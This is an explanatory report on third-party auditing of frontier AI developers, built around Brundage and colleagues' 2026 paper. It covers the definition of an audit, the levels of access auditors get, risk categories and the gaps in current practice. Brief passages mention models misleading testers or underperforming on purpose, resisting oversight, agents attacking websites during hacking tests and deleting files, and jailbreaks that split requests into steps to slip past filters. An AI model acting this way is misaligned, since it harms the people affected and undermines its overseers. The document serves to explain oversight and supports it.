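# Third-Party Auditing of Frontier AI: Definition, Scope, Access and Current Practice

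## Why outsiders are asked to check frontier AI companies

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes a report with claims about the model's safety and security. The company typically says that it tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that it added safeguards to stop the model from giving such help. It may also say that thieves cannot steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Frontier AI auditing is the proposal that experts independent of the company should check such claims using the company's confidential material.

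Readers of a company's report on its own tests can check almost none of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public documents tend to leave out the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds under other conditions, and whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Trying the product helps only a little. A customer who asks a chatbot for malware and gets a refusal learns only how it responded to that request. The customer cannot examine models that the company runs only in-house, or find out how well it guards its servers by using the chatbot. Kahn (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that consumers, businesses and governments "simply have to trust what the AI labs say about these tests".

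### The terms, by way of one release

Most of the vocabulary comes up during a single release, so this example uses an imaginary company with a new model that is good at programming.

Brundage and colleagues define a *frontier model* as one whose results across a wide range of general ability tests are at most a year behind those of the best existing models. The threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model that would have had the top scores two years ago no longer qualifies.

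Before releasing a model, the company consults its *safety framework*, its own policy on which dangers to test for and what to do when it finds one. For example, the company might commit to tightening security before it releases any model that can break into computer networks unaided. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have policies of this general kind.

The version of the model that customers will get refuses to write attack code, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to write it. Testers therefore use a *helpful-only model*, a variant that the company has trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones.

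If the system has the ability, the company adds *safeguards*, which are technical measures or processes that keep the system from causing harm. One example is a second model that reads each conversation and cuts off any that looks like preparation for an attack. *Red-teaming* means attacking the system on purpose to find weaknesses. A red-teamer might break a forbidden request into ten innocent-looking ones and check whether the filter catches them. How much red-teaming finds depends on the red-teamer's skill, so a failed attack is fairly weak evidence that a safeguard is strong.

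The company then reports the results in a *system card*, a document on the model's properties and risks that usually comes out with the model. In our imaginary card, the company might give the share of hacking exercises the model completed and mention that an outside firm attacked the filter. Real companies sometimes don't name the outside firm, which makes it hard for anyone to follow up.

That firm's access limited what it could find out. With *black-box* access, testers send prompts and read answers, much as paying customers do. *Gray-box* access also lets them see some of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering, which might include a statement that the prompt looks like a test. *White-box* access extends to the weights, the architecture and the activations (the values inside the network while it processes a prompt), so researchers can look for signs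 of an ability that the answers do not reveal. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

### The argument

The case for auditing rests on three premises:

1. Developers have incentives to judge their own models leniently, and they see only part of the risk that their models pose to everyone else.
2. Publishing more cannot close the gap, because some of the details should stay confidential and many take an expert to interpret.
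3. Other industries have a similar problem and deal with it through independent reviewers, who see the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

Frontier AI developers should therefore open themselves to the same kind of reviewer. This last step is an argument from analogy, so it depends heavily on the precedents.

The argument about incentives is the easiest to accept. A developer wants its model to be capable, early and popular, but it also decides when the model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off prematurely to meet a launch date. They also think that insiders miss things, because members of a close team tend to suppress their doubts (groupthink) and may lack expertise that outsiders have. As evidence, they cite the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government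 bodies that test models before release and have found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is evidence that outside testing catches flaws, but it doesn't show how many of them the companies' own staff would have caught a little later.

Insiders know far more than any outside auditor, because they trained the model and hold the logs. Brundage and colleagues accept this, but argue that even a well-informed statement may be worth little to people who have reason to doubt the speaker's motives. They therefore see the auditor's job as getting at what insiders know and testing it, which adds to a company's internal safety work rather than replacing it. A disaster would badly hurt the company, which gives it a reason to be careful, but much of the harm would fall on people outside it. Competition weakens that incentive further, because a careless developer can make the same claims as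 a careful one without the expense of being careful.

Publication would be simpler than auditing, but it has limits. A detailed description of a safeguard can help people break it, and companies already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some systems also never reach the public, since a developer may keep a dangerous model for internal use or give a less guarded version to selected customers. Brundage and colleagues add that future systems may consist of several interacting models whose final answer reveals little about how they reached it, and that a capable model might mislead its testers or perform badly on purpose. These last two points are reasons not to judge a system by its outputs alone, and they would support deep access for auditors even if companies had nothing to hide.

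The paper argues that developers could and should publish more than they do, but publication can't replace auditing. Some material, such as a plan of the defences around a model's weights, should stay secret, and somebody has to check what is published. Sceptics may suspect that companies often call material "confidential" because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable, and may want it published instead. The best answer to them seems to be that an auditor could judge whether a company had good grounds for redacting a passage, which an ordinary reader can't do.

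Outside checks on AI companies have precedents. Companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers. They hire penetration testers, security experts who break into a client's systems with permission and report how they did it. They also send products to testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year. These outsiders work under confidentiality agreements, and in many of these cases the public or a business partner learns the result without seeing the confidential information.

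These arrangements have sometimes failed badly. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard, which later collapsed in fraud scandals. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases and do not treat any industry as a gold standard. They still favor auditing, but they read the failures as warnings about how to set it up, above all about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income.

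A harder objection is that reviewers may not know what to look for, which better rules on payment will not fix. Food inspectors can draw on a century of research, but the science of AI safety is young and its standards are unsettled, as the paper acknowledges. An auditor without standards can only check whether a company kept its own promises, so a company that promised almost nothing would pass. The paper proposes that auditors also apply the law and the industry's informal best practices, and that each audit be graded by how much confidence it deserves. It describes the top two of its four grades as out of reach for now, for technical and organisational reasons. The precedents therefore give good reason to think that confidential review can work as an institution, but much less reason to think that anyone can yet do it to a high standard for AI.

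### Why the case does not depend on catastrophe

The case for outside audits holds even if AI never causes a very large disaster, though many people who want audits worry that it will. *The Launch of AVERI*, the post in which Brundage announced his new institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Whole industries grew up to make electrical goods safe and to protect credit card numbers online, and the people who built them were not predicting catastrophe. Brundage argues that AI now gets less scrutiny than normal technologies do, which is too little even if AI is a normal technology and a worse shortfall if it is more dangerous.

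Audits would also have commercial benefits. A hospital or bank that wants to build on a frontier model can hardly investigate the developer on its own, and an audit would spare each buyer from trying. Insurers have trouble pricing new and poorly understood risks, and some exclude AI harms altogether; audits would give them information on which to base prices. Brundage and colleagues expect a legal benefit too. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying these systems, and a company that relied on a recognised audit could use it later to show that it had taken care.

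In his interview with Kahn, Brundage suggested that audits might come about without a law. Corporate customers could demand them before buying, and insurers before writing a policy. Investors also have a motive, particularly once a developer is a listed company whose shareholders can sue. The history of product testing supports this forecast only in part. Some manufacturers pay for certification because shoppers avoid goods without it, but Brundage and colleagues observe that it has often taken a legal mandate to get all of them to do so. If only some AI developers volunteer for audits, they pay the costs while the public remains exposed to the risks from the others.

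Different users also need different things from an audit. A firm choosing between two chatbots wants to reduce its uncertainty at reasonable cost. Two governments that distrust each other would want to rule out deliberate deception. An audit strict enough to do that would burden the firm, and the lighter audit that suits the firm would be useless to the governments. Grades of assurance have been proposed in place of a single standard for this reason.

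### The paper and the institute behind it

The paper, by Brundage and colleagues, dates from January 2026 and is now in its fourth version. The Alan Turing Institute's online record dates the preprint to 7 February. Its 48 authors list 27 affiliations between them, with four writing as independents. The affiliations include the universities of Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Yale; METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models; the product-safety company UL Solutions; and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. No author lists a frontier developer as an affiliation.

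According to a notice on the first page, only Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim in the paper, and no author speaks for an employer. The paper's recommendations are therefore not evidence of METR's or Stanford's position, or of agreement among all 48 authors. Several of the organisations would also gain work or influence if audits became common, which is a reason to examine the claims about demand closely, though it does not refute the argument.

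Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser and left in October 2024. He told Kahn he had learned there that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank in the United States, and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026 together with the paper. AVERI aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It does not intend to become an auditing firm, though Brundage mentions plans for a few pilot audits to show that such audits are possible.

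At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several individuals, and current and former employees below executive rank at frontier AI companies. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the funding. Two donors, the AI Underwriting Company and the non-profit Fathom, are also listed as affiliations on the paper. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models, so some of the companies it wants audited may also support it in kind.

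The idea is older than the institute. Manheim, Martin and colleagues cite 2022 work by Raji and colleagues on methods for auditing AI's effects on society, and 2023 work by Mökander and colleagues and by Shevlane and colleagues on audits and evaluations for safety. Brundage and colleagues also draw on surveys of the algorithmic auditing field, frameworks for companies' internal audits, and proposals for outside scrutiny of large language models. Brundage and dozens of co-authors had already recommended third-party audits in 2020, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper on how developers could make claims that others can verify.

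## What counts as a frontier AI audit

Brundage and his co-authors defined "frontier AI audit" narrowly, but most people who talk about AI audits use the word more loosely. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, auditing is simply what AI evaluators do for the companies that hire them. When executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety document at the White House in September 2026, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under that wording, a company could apparently keep its promise with any of the evaluations NPR describes, which range from putting questions to a model to assessing a company's safety protocols. The term has no settled legal meaning either. Jefferson Public Radio reports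 that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise in November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

### The definition, clause by clause

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as two activities that draw on the same kind of evidence:

- "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims";
- "evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards";
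- for both, "deep, secure access to non-public information".

A *third party* is an organisation outside the developer. The paper's reason for using outsiders is to avoid conflicts of interest, so being a separate company isn't quite enough. An outside firm that owned shares in the developer, for example, would have a conflict.

*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. The paper's example is a figure for the computing power used to train a model. An auditor can begin to verify the figure by comparing it with records from the company's data centres. Finding the same figure in a second company document confirms very little.

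*Evaluation* is a much wider term that covers any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation that runs it, including a quiz for a chatbot. The phrase *against relevant standards* narrows it. A model's score of 40% on a set of hacking exercises is a measurement, but finding that the company broke its own safety framework by releasing the model with that score is a judgement against a standard. Such standards, whether company policies, laws or industry practice, are still unsettled. Most of the regulations that Brundage and colleagues reviewed require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about what must be in it.

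*Systems and practices* means that the auditor examines how the company behaves as well as what it has built, while model testing covers only the product.

The paper ties the depth required for *deep, secure access* to how dangerous the systems seem and how much confidence the audit is meant to give, so two audits with very different access could both qualify. *Non-public information* is easier to apply, because it depends only on whether the developer showed the auditor something confidential.

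The definition also limits audits to *developers*, which train models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing model can do, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A bank that puts its logo on someone else's chatbot is not a developer. The paper concentrates on developers because one improvement to a model benefits every product built on it, and because an audit of the bank would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

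Both activities are necessary. If a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an example from the paper, an auditor can confirm the claim without giving anyone useful information. Brundage and colleagues found little verification in outside testing, partly because developers had made few claims precise enough to verify. Companies' frameworks often set very high bars for unacceptable risk, and their statements about how well safeguards work were often vague.

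Evaluation without verification is also incomplete. An outside team might test a model thoroughly and judge it safe by the best available standards, but never check the system card. Customers who rely on the card would still not know whether the safeguards it describes are running on the product they bought. Under the paper's general definition, an audit may confirm a company's statements, its compliance with standards, or both. Frontier AI auditing includes both, although a single audit may focus on one area of risk.

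### A test with four conditions

The definition reduces to four conditions:

1. *Outsider.* The people who reach the conclusion work for an organisation other than the developer and have no stake in the result.
2. *Claims.* They establish whether specific safety or security claims by the developer are true.
3. *Standards.* They judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.
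4. *Access.* They use confidential information, under secure arrangements, that is deep enough to support their conclusion.

The definition sets no minimum level of rigour, so the word "rigorous" doesn't add a fifth condition. The paper instead grades the rigour of audits on its four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

The definition omits some features that readers may expect of an audit. Brundage and colleagues include three of them in their design principles for a mature system of auditing: auditors should choose their own methods, state which assurance level they worked at, and have a summary of their conclusions published. An engagement could therefore meet the definition even if the company chose the tests and the auditor reported secretly to its board. Such an engagement might help the board, but it would not help customers or governments.

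The paper is less consistent about whether audits must be repeated. The definition in its introduction includes "ongoing" evaluation and claims about systems throughout their development and deployment, so a single audit before release would not meet it. The shorter versions in the summary and glossary leave these words out. They fit the rest of the proposal better, since an AAL-1 audit is designed to be a time-limited look at one system.

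### Hard cases

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could set one up. In principle, such a department has unrestricted access to internal information, so it would have more access than almost any outside auditor. But it does not meet the outsider condition, and Brundage and colleagues say that an internal audit function is not independent enough to give credible assurance on its own.

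In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Only METR's review could count towards an audit, regardless of the quality of the internal one.

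An outsourced internal audit function, an option that Gomez and colleagues discuss, is harder to classify. The auditors are outsiders, but they work for the board. If they checked claims and practices against standards and had no other business with the company, it seems right to count their work as a frontier AI audit. The board might keep their report private, but the definition doesn't require publication.

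A benchmark run on the public product is easy to classify. A university team that puts a thousand test questions to a chatbot through its ordinary interface uses no confidential information, however good the questions are. Brundage and colleagues still value this kind of work, which is easier to scale than work that relies on confidential material. It can sometimes settle a claim, as when a company says that its model never writes malware and a tester gets it to write some. Showing from outside that a safeguard works across all the ways people use a system is far harder.

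Safety rankings come closer to meeting the third condition, because they assess companies as well as models. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index all grade developers' published policies. They usually fall short on access. The AI Safety Index is slightly harder to classify, because the experts who score the companies probably include some with non-public information. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from the structured and explicit use of confidential evidence. The distinction seems sound, because readers can't tell which private information affected a score, and the company never opened its records for anyone to check that information.

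In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. The security industry uses bounties to supplement formal penetration tests, and they bring in more people than any audit team could. But a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because it may only mean that few skilled people looked. Nobody in a bounty programme is responsible for an overall judgement either. The payment also conflicts with one of the paper's rules for auditors, that their fee should not depend on what they find. Paying for findings is meant to motivate bounty hunters to find problems, but it would give an auditor a reason to exaggerate them.

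Conventional security certificates are the hardest of these cases to classify. Developers commission SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine a company's controls over data, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In both, outsiders inspect confidential records, check what the company says about its controls and compare its practices with a written standard. This appears to meet the definition of an audit, but it covers little of the subject. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside checks on the protection of model weights, and on attacks specific to machine learning, are much less developed than ordinary security auditing. Gomez and colleagues similarly say that such certificates increase confidence in discrete technical claims. A certificate is best seen as a real audit of one part of a frontier developer, and it is not evidence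 about whether the model helps people build weapons. Brundage and colleagues would have the lead auditor obtain the security assessors' findings and look for gaps between their work and the AI-specific risks.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

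The tests put models into simulated situations to see how they tended to behave. Anthropic looked for behaviours including flattering the user, whistleblowing, trying to preserve themselves and helping people with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). It also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The models were already publicly available, but were tested with some external safeguards switched off.

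Whether a rival counts as an outsider is debatable. It is a different organisation with plenty of expertise, but it sells competing products and could gain by making the other company look bad. It could also go easy on the other company in the hope of the same treatment, since each was testing the other at the same time. The published results do not suggest that Anthropic used the exercise to attack OpenAI, because according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude. But one such result doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and the paper's standard for auditors is freedom from commercial influence.

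The exercise falls short more clearly on the other conditions. Each company measured how the other's models behave, but neither set out to verify particular claims in the other's system cards or to examine how the other decides on releases and protects its servers. With some safeguards switched off, the testers had slightly more access than a paying customer, but they were still testing public models. OpenAI itself said the tests were not full threat models, meaning complete accounts of how a harm could come about. Brundage and colleagues list the exercise among recent encouraging developments and accurately call it a pair of "reciprocal safety assessments".

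The exercise was still worth doing. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as explaining that "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". That is a reason for people who know how to write tests to share them, whether or not they are independent enough to audit each other.

### How close to the frontier

The definition applies only to developers of *frontier* AI, which the paper identifies with a time lag of one year. In symbols, let S(t) be the best score on a broad set of general ability tests at time t. A system with score s is then a frontier system at time t if

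s ≥ S(t − 1 year).

Suppose that the best score was 60 a year ago and is 80 today. The threshold is now 60, so a system that scores 65 qualifies. Next year the threshold will be 80, whether or not anyone has beaten that score. The system that scores 65 will then drop out, although it can do as much harm as before. If the record is still 80, a system that scores 79 will also be out of scope, despite being nearly as capable as the best in the world. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that faster progress would bring in many more.

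Brundage and colleagues chose ability as the criterion because it relates more directly to danger than the money or computing power that went into a system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has a similar definition, under which a model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum also accepts tests of specific high-risk abilities as a measure. Brundage and colleagues' definition also covers whole systems, including a model's tools and surrounding software. Under their definition, a model trained on biological data that was mediocre at everything except designing pathogens would not be frontier AI. They acknowledge this and suggest that further thresholds for particular risks could bring in such models.

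Regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to measure and let a company know in advance whether it is covered. These proxies can become less accurate as development methods change. Early rules were based on the computing power used in *pre-training*, the first stage of training a language model, when that was a reasonable guide to ability. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and on letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and pre-training figures don't include the computing power used for either.

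If the threshold is too low, small companies may give up on products because they can't afford the audit, and auditors who face a sudden rush of work may do it badly. A threshold that is too high leaves dangerous systems unexamined. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. They also outline a narrower group for closer scrutiny, made up of companies that within the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. They think the choice of threshold makes little difference to their basic proposal. That seems right about how an audit should work, but the choice greatly affects which companies must be audited.

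### Developers who publish their weights

Some developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and copy. The definition of frontier AI doesn't exclude these models, so a developer of one that scores within the one-year lag is a frontier developer. But Brundage and colleagues concentrate on closed-weight models and say that only some of their proposals are relevant to open ones. They explain that they designed much of their framework to get around access problems that open models don't always have, and that safeguards and governance are quite different for open models.

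The first reason is valid but limited. An outside researcher with the weights can examine the model without anyone's permission. But the researcher can't learn from the weights what the company found in its own tests, who approved the release, or what doubts the staff had. That information remains confidential, and the argument for having an outsider check it is the same as for any other developer. The second reason is stronger. A company can later add a filter to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Most of the auditing of an open model would therefore have to happen before release, and continuous monitoring by the developer would matter much less.

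In the paper's example of how this might look, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They saw confidential drafts, which paid special attention to whether someone could train the model further to make it more dangerous. This was a review of one release and not a full audit, but it shows that outsiders can examine confidential material about an open model early enough to affect the release decision. The missing part of the framework therefore looks more like unfinished work than a principled exemption. Its absence matters in the meantime because the paper's survey of practice found that several open-weight developers were among the less consistent users of outside assessment.

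### Practice at the turn of 2026

That survey describes the situation in December 2025, before events in 2026 led to new demands for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues divided current practice into nine dimensions.

| Dimension | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Reporting | System cards often mention outside testers only in general terms. Google DeepMind typically does not name them. |
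| Access | Most testers see only what ordinary users see. The deepest pilots added models' written reasoning, helpful-only models, some confidential documents and one staff interview. |
| Rigour | Testers rarely have more than a few weeks and often have only days. |
| Standardisation | Developers and testers negotiate separate, confidential contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a first standard, AEF-1. |
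| Continuous monitoring | Tests are snapshots, and developers often change a system without giving testers early access to the new version. |
| Scope | Testers look mainly at models' dangerous abilities and, increasingly, at tendencies such as deception. The survey found no explicit outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. |
| Scale | Participation is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with testers; Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. The survey found no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. |
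| Independence | Testers who want access to the next model depend on the developer's goodwill. |
| Maturity | Probably only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI for safety. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, and METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees. |

Testers also faced tight limits on how many requests they could send, faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and models that the provider updated or replaced with a weaker version partway through. Changing the model can invalidate the results, and outsiders often cannot detect the change.

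Brundage and colleagues used published work where they could and otherwise relied on their own experience. Several work for organisations that do this testing, so they are well placed to know about bad contracts and short deadlines. Gomez and colleagues, writing in the same month, reached a similar view, finding little evidence that outside assurance extended to governance across a whole company or to compliance with safety frameworks. The two papers are not entirely independent, since Gomez and colleagues thank one of Brundage's co-authors for his advice. But both papers agree on the main point, that outsiders mostly measured models. They seldom confirmed claims or judged how a company behaves, as the second and third conditions of the test require.

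### Whether any audit has happened yet

Brundage and colleagues appear inconsistent about whether frontier AI auditing exists yet. They introduce their survey by saying that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", but later in the same part of the paper they call METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report one of the first AAL-1 audits. Elsewhere they describe AAL-1 as achievable now.

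One way to reconcile them is to assume the authors mean that nobody yet carries out audits as a regular, standardised service for the whole industry. That is compatible with a handful of early examples, just as a country can have had a few surgical operations before it has a surgical profession. But the phrase "as we define it" makes this reading difficult, because the definition describes an activity and doesn't require it to be common.

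The other way is to accept that AAL-1 falls below the definition. According to the paper, auditors at that level take the company's formal statements largely at face value. Verification means finding out whether a claim is true, so an auditor who accepts a claim on trust has not verified it. An AAL-1 auditor may verify some claims and trust the company on others, but the more it relies on trust, the less its work fits the definition. The access is also modest, and few people would readily call it "deep". Auditors typically query several versions of a model from outside, with its written reasoning visible, and see a limited amount of confidential material about one system.

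The paper acknowledges that engagements at AAL-1 would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. It includes them because they give better evidence than a company's word alone and offer a starting point for auditing. Accountants call an engagement that gives only limited assurance a "review" and reserve "audit" for one that gives reasonable assurance, a higher level that the paper's glossary matches to AAL-2. METR's work on the sabotage report fits the definition of a review fairly well. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence and had access to confidential material, but it did not inspect the company as a whole.

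Developers are more likely to agree to an early AAL-1 engagement if it is called an audit. But a company could then announce that it had passed an audit after outsiders spent three weeks sending prompts to a single model, and most customers would assume a much more thorough examination. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level for this reason. It is safer to reserve "audit" for work that meets all four conditions and to call the early AAL-1 engagements reviews.

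## The risks and the parts of a company that an audit covers

An auditor has to decide which risks to look for and how much of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues favour a broad scope, in which auditors cover four categories of risk and draw conclusions about the company as a whole.

### The four categories

Brundage and colleagues choose the risks an audit should cover by their cause. They say it should cover harms directly traceable to something the company did or failed to do, and they list four categories as a minimum.

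*Intentional misuse* means using an AI system to do harm on purpose, as when a gang has a chatbot write thousands of personalised fraud emails. It also includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale disinformation, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent.

*Unintended system behaviour* covers harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted. For example, a coding assistant might permanently delete files that its user only wanted it to sort. In a more serious case in 2026, AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Brundage and colleagues also put loss of control in this category, whether people can no longer monitor a system or the system actively resists them. Some other taxonomies list loss of control separately, because a system that competently pursues the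 wrong goal isn't having an accident in the usual sense.

*Information security* covers theft of a company's important assets and tampering with them. An employee might copy a model's weights and sell them, or an intruder might read customers' conversations.

*Emergent social phenomena* are harms that arise from interactions between people and AI, often without an attacker or an obvious malfunction. For example, a lonely user may talk to a chatbot for hours a day and come to depend on it emotionally. The category also includes psychosis that AI brings on or worsens, and self-harm that chatbots make easier.

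In each category, the auditor has to verify the company's claims and judge its practices. Suppose a company says that its chatbot directs users who mention suicide to a helpline. The auditor would check whether the chatbot still does so after three hours of conversation, then compare the company's handling of such users with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

Brundage and colleagues leave out *structural risks*, which arise as AI changes the society around it. Their examples include workers losing skills because they let AI do their analysis, the transformation of the economy, and a society that copes worse with power cuts because so much depends on AI. These risks seem to fail the test of direct cause, because no single developer's decision produces them. Brundage and colleagues don't oppose auditing such risks, and think that requiring companies to disclose more might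 help with them.

Social and structural harms are hard to separate. An audit covers one person's dependence on a chatbot but not a whole profession's, even though the same decision to make the product hard to stop using could contribute to both.

### How well the list fits

Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The four categories covered all but two groups of incidents. Some incidents did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable at driving but are not general-purpose systems. Others did not cause very significant harm, such as a machine learning book that contained made-up citations.

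This is decent evidence that the authors did not forget a common type of incident, but it is weaker than it sounds. "Unintended system behaviour" is broad enough to cover almost any malfunction, and the authors decided which harms were significant enough to count. The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. An applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that software was involved, and a company whose model weights are stolen has reasons to keep quiet. Incidents can also be grouped in other ways, such as by the six mechanisms of harm that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified in its study of AI incidents.

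The paper also compares its categories with the safety policies of seven companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with three sets of public rules: California's frontier AI law (SB 53), New York's frontier AI law (the RAISE Act), and the EU Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models.

| Category | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
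| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the categories "largely map onto" these documents. That is generous, since only five of the twelve entries in the table are marked "fully", and three of those are for information security. The gaps matter because, without an outside standard, an auditor can do little more than hold a company to its own promises. For example, an auditor in California examining emotional dependence on a chatbot would find nothing about it in SB 53 and only partial coverage in the companies' own policies.

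### Why the unit is the company

An audit of one model or product would be cheaper and easier to define, but its findings could be correct and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which occurs when someone examines one part, or a simplified version of the whole, and draws a conclusion about the whole. They think this is especially likely with frontier developers because the risks depend on how systems and internal processes interact, much of this is confidential and changes quickly, and auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to understand instead of what is most dangerous. They describe four ways it happens.

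*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers run many models and versions at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools. For example, an auditor might examine the public chatbot when the developer has also sent a customised copy of the weights to a customer's data centre. If that copy has weaker safeguards, it could be much riskier than the chatbot, and readers of the audit would not know it existed.

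*Configuration drift* happens when a system changes after it has been audited. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in March, when it can only write text. In April the developer lets it browse the web and run programs, and relaxes a filter that had annoyed customers. The weights are the same, but the audit no longer describes the product people use. The audit may even have been wrong in March, if the auditor tested a trial version or didn't know that the company sent some users to a different model at busy times. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring partly for this reason.

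Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined, a problem called *non-compositional safety and security*. For example, a model might refuse a chat request to plan an attack on a company's network. The same model may carry out the attack when it is connected to software that gives it tools and splits the job into small steps, because no single step looks like an attack. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk a company poses, since a model with a worrying tendency to deceive people may pose little risk in a system with strong controls.

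The fourth error, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company might check its customers' identities, limit their requests and watch for abuse, but keep its model's weights on a server that hundreds of employees can read. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier AI companies, and they think there are probably many similar cases that are not public.

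Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also treat safety as a property of a whole system of people and machines. Brundage and colleagues draw on those industries to argue that analyzing the whole system gives better evidence than analyzing components alone. The hacking tests of 2026 also support a broader audit, because the agents did their damage during an evaluation. An auditor who looked only at how customers use the released product would have missed the danger.

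### A safe chatbot in a risky company

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's flagship chatbot for six weeks. The auditor sends it 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, in several languages and using all the common jailbreak techniques, and the chatbot refuses nearly all of them. The auditor correctly reports that the chatbot reliably refuses dangerous requests.

The developer also runs a variant of the same model for its own engineers. It trained most of the refusals out of this variant because they interfered with the engineers' work on security software. The variant can change code in the developer's repositories and start jobs on its servers, and nobody reads the variant's logs.

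An employee with a grudge could use the variant to write malware. The variant could misread an instruction and delete backups. An intruder who stole one engineer's password would gain a capable hacking assistant that already had access to the company's network. The company therefore has serious problems with misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and the auditor could miss all of them even after sending the chatbot another 5,000 requests.

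Some invented figures show how little the flagship may matter. Suppose that the chance of a serious incident within a year is 1 in 10,000 for the chatbot and 1 in 100 for the variant. The chance that the company has at least one serious incident can't be lower than the larger of these:

P(company) ≥ max(P(chatbot), P(variant)) = 1/100.

If the developer made the chatbot ten times safer, the company's overall risk would barely move.

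The auditor ran the tests correctly, but a customer or minister would be wrong to conclude from the report that the developer has dangerous requests under control. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions under which findings about one part of a company hold for the whole company. Here the list would have to include the assumption that the company does not also run a less-guarded version of the model. A reader who saw this assumption would probably ask whether it was true.

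### Models, hardware and governance

To reach a conclusion about the company, the lead auditor should combine three views of it, which Brundage and colleagues call lenses.

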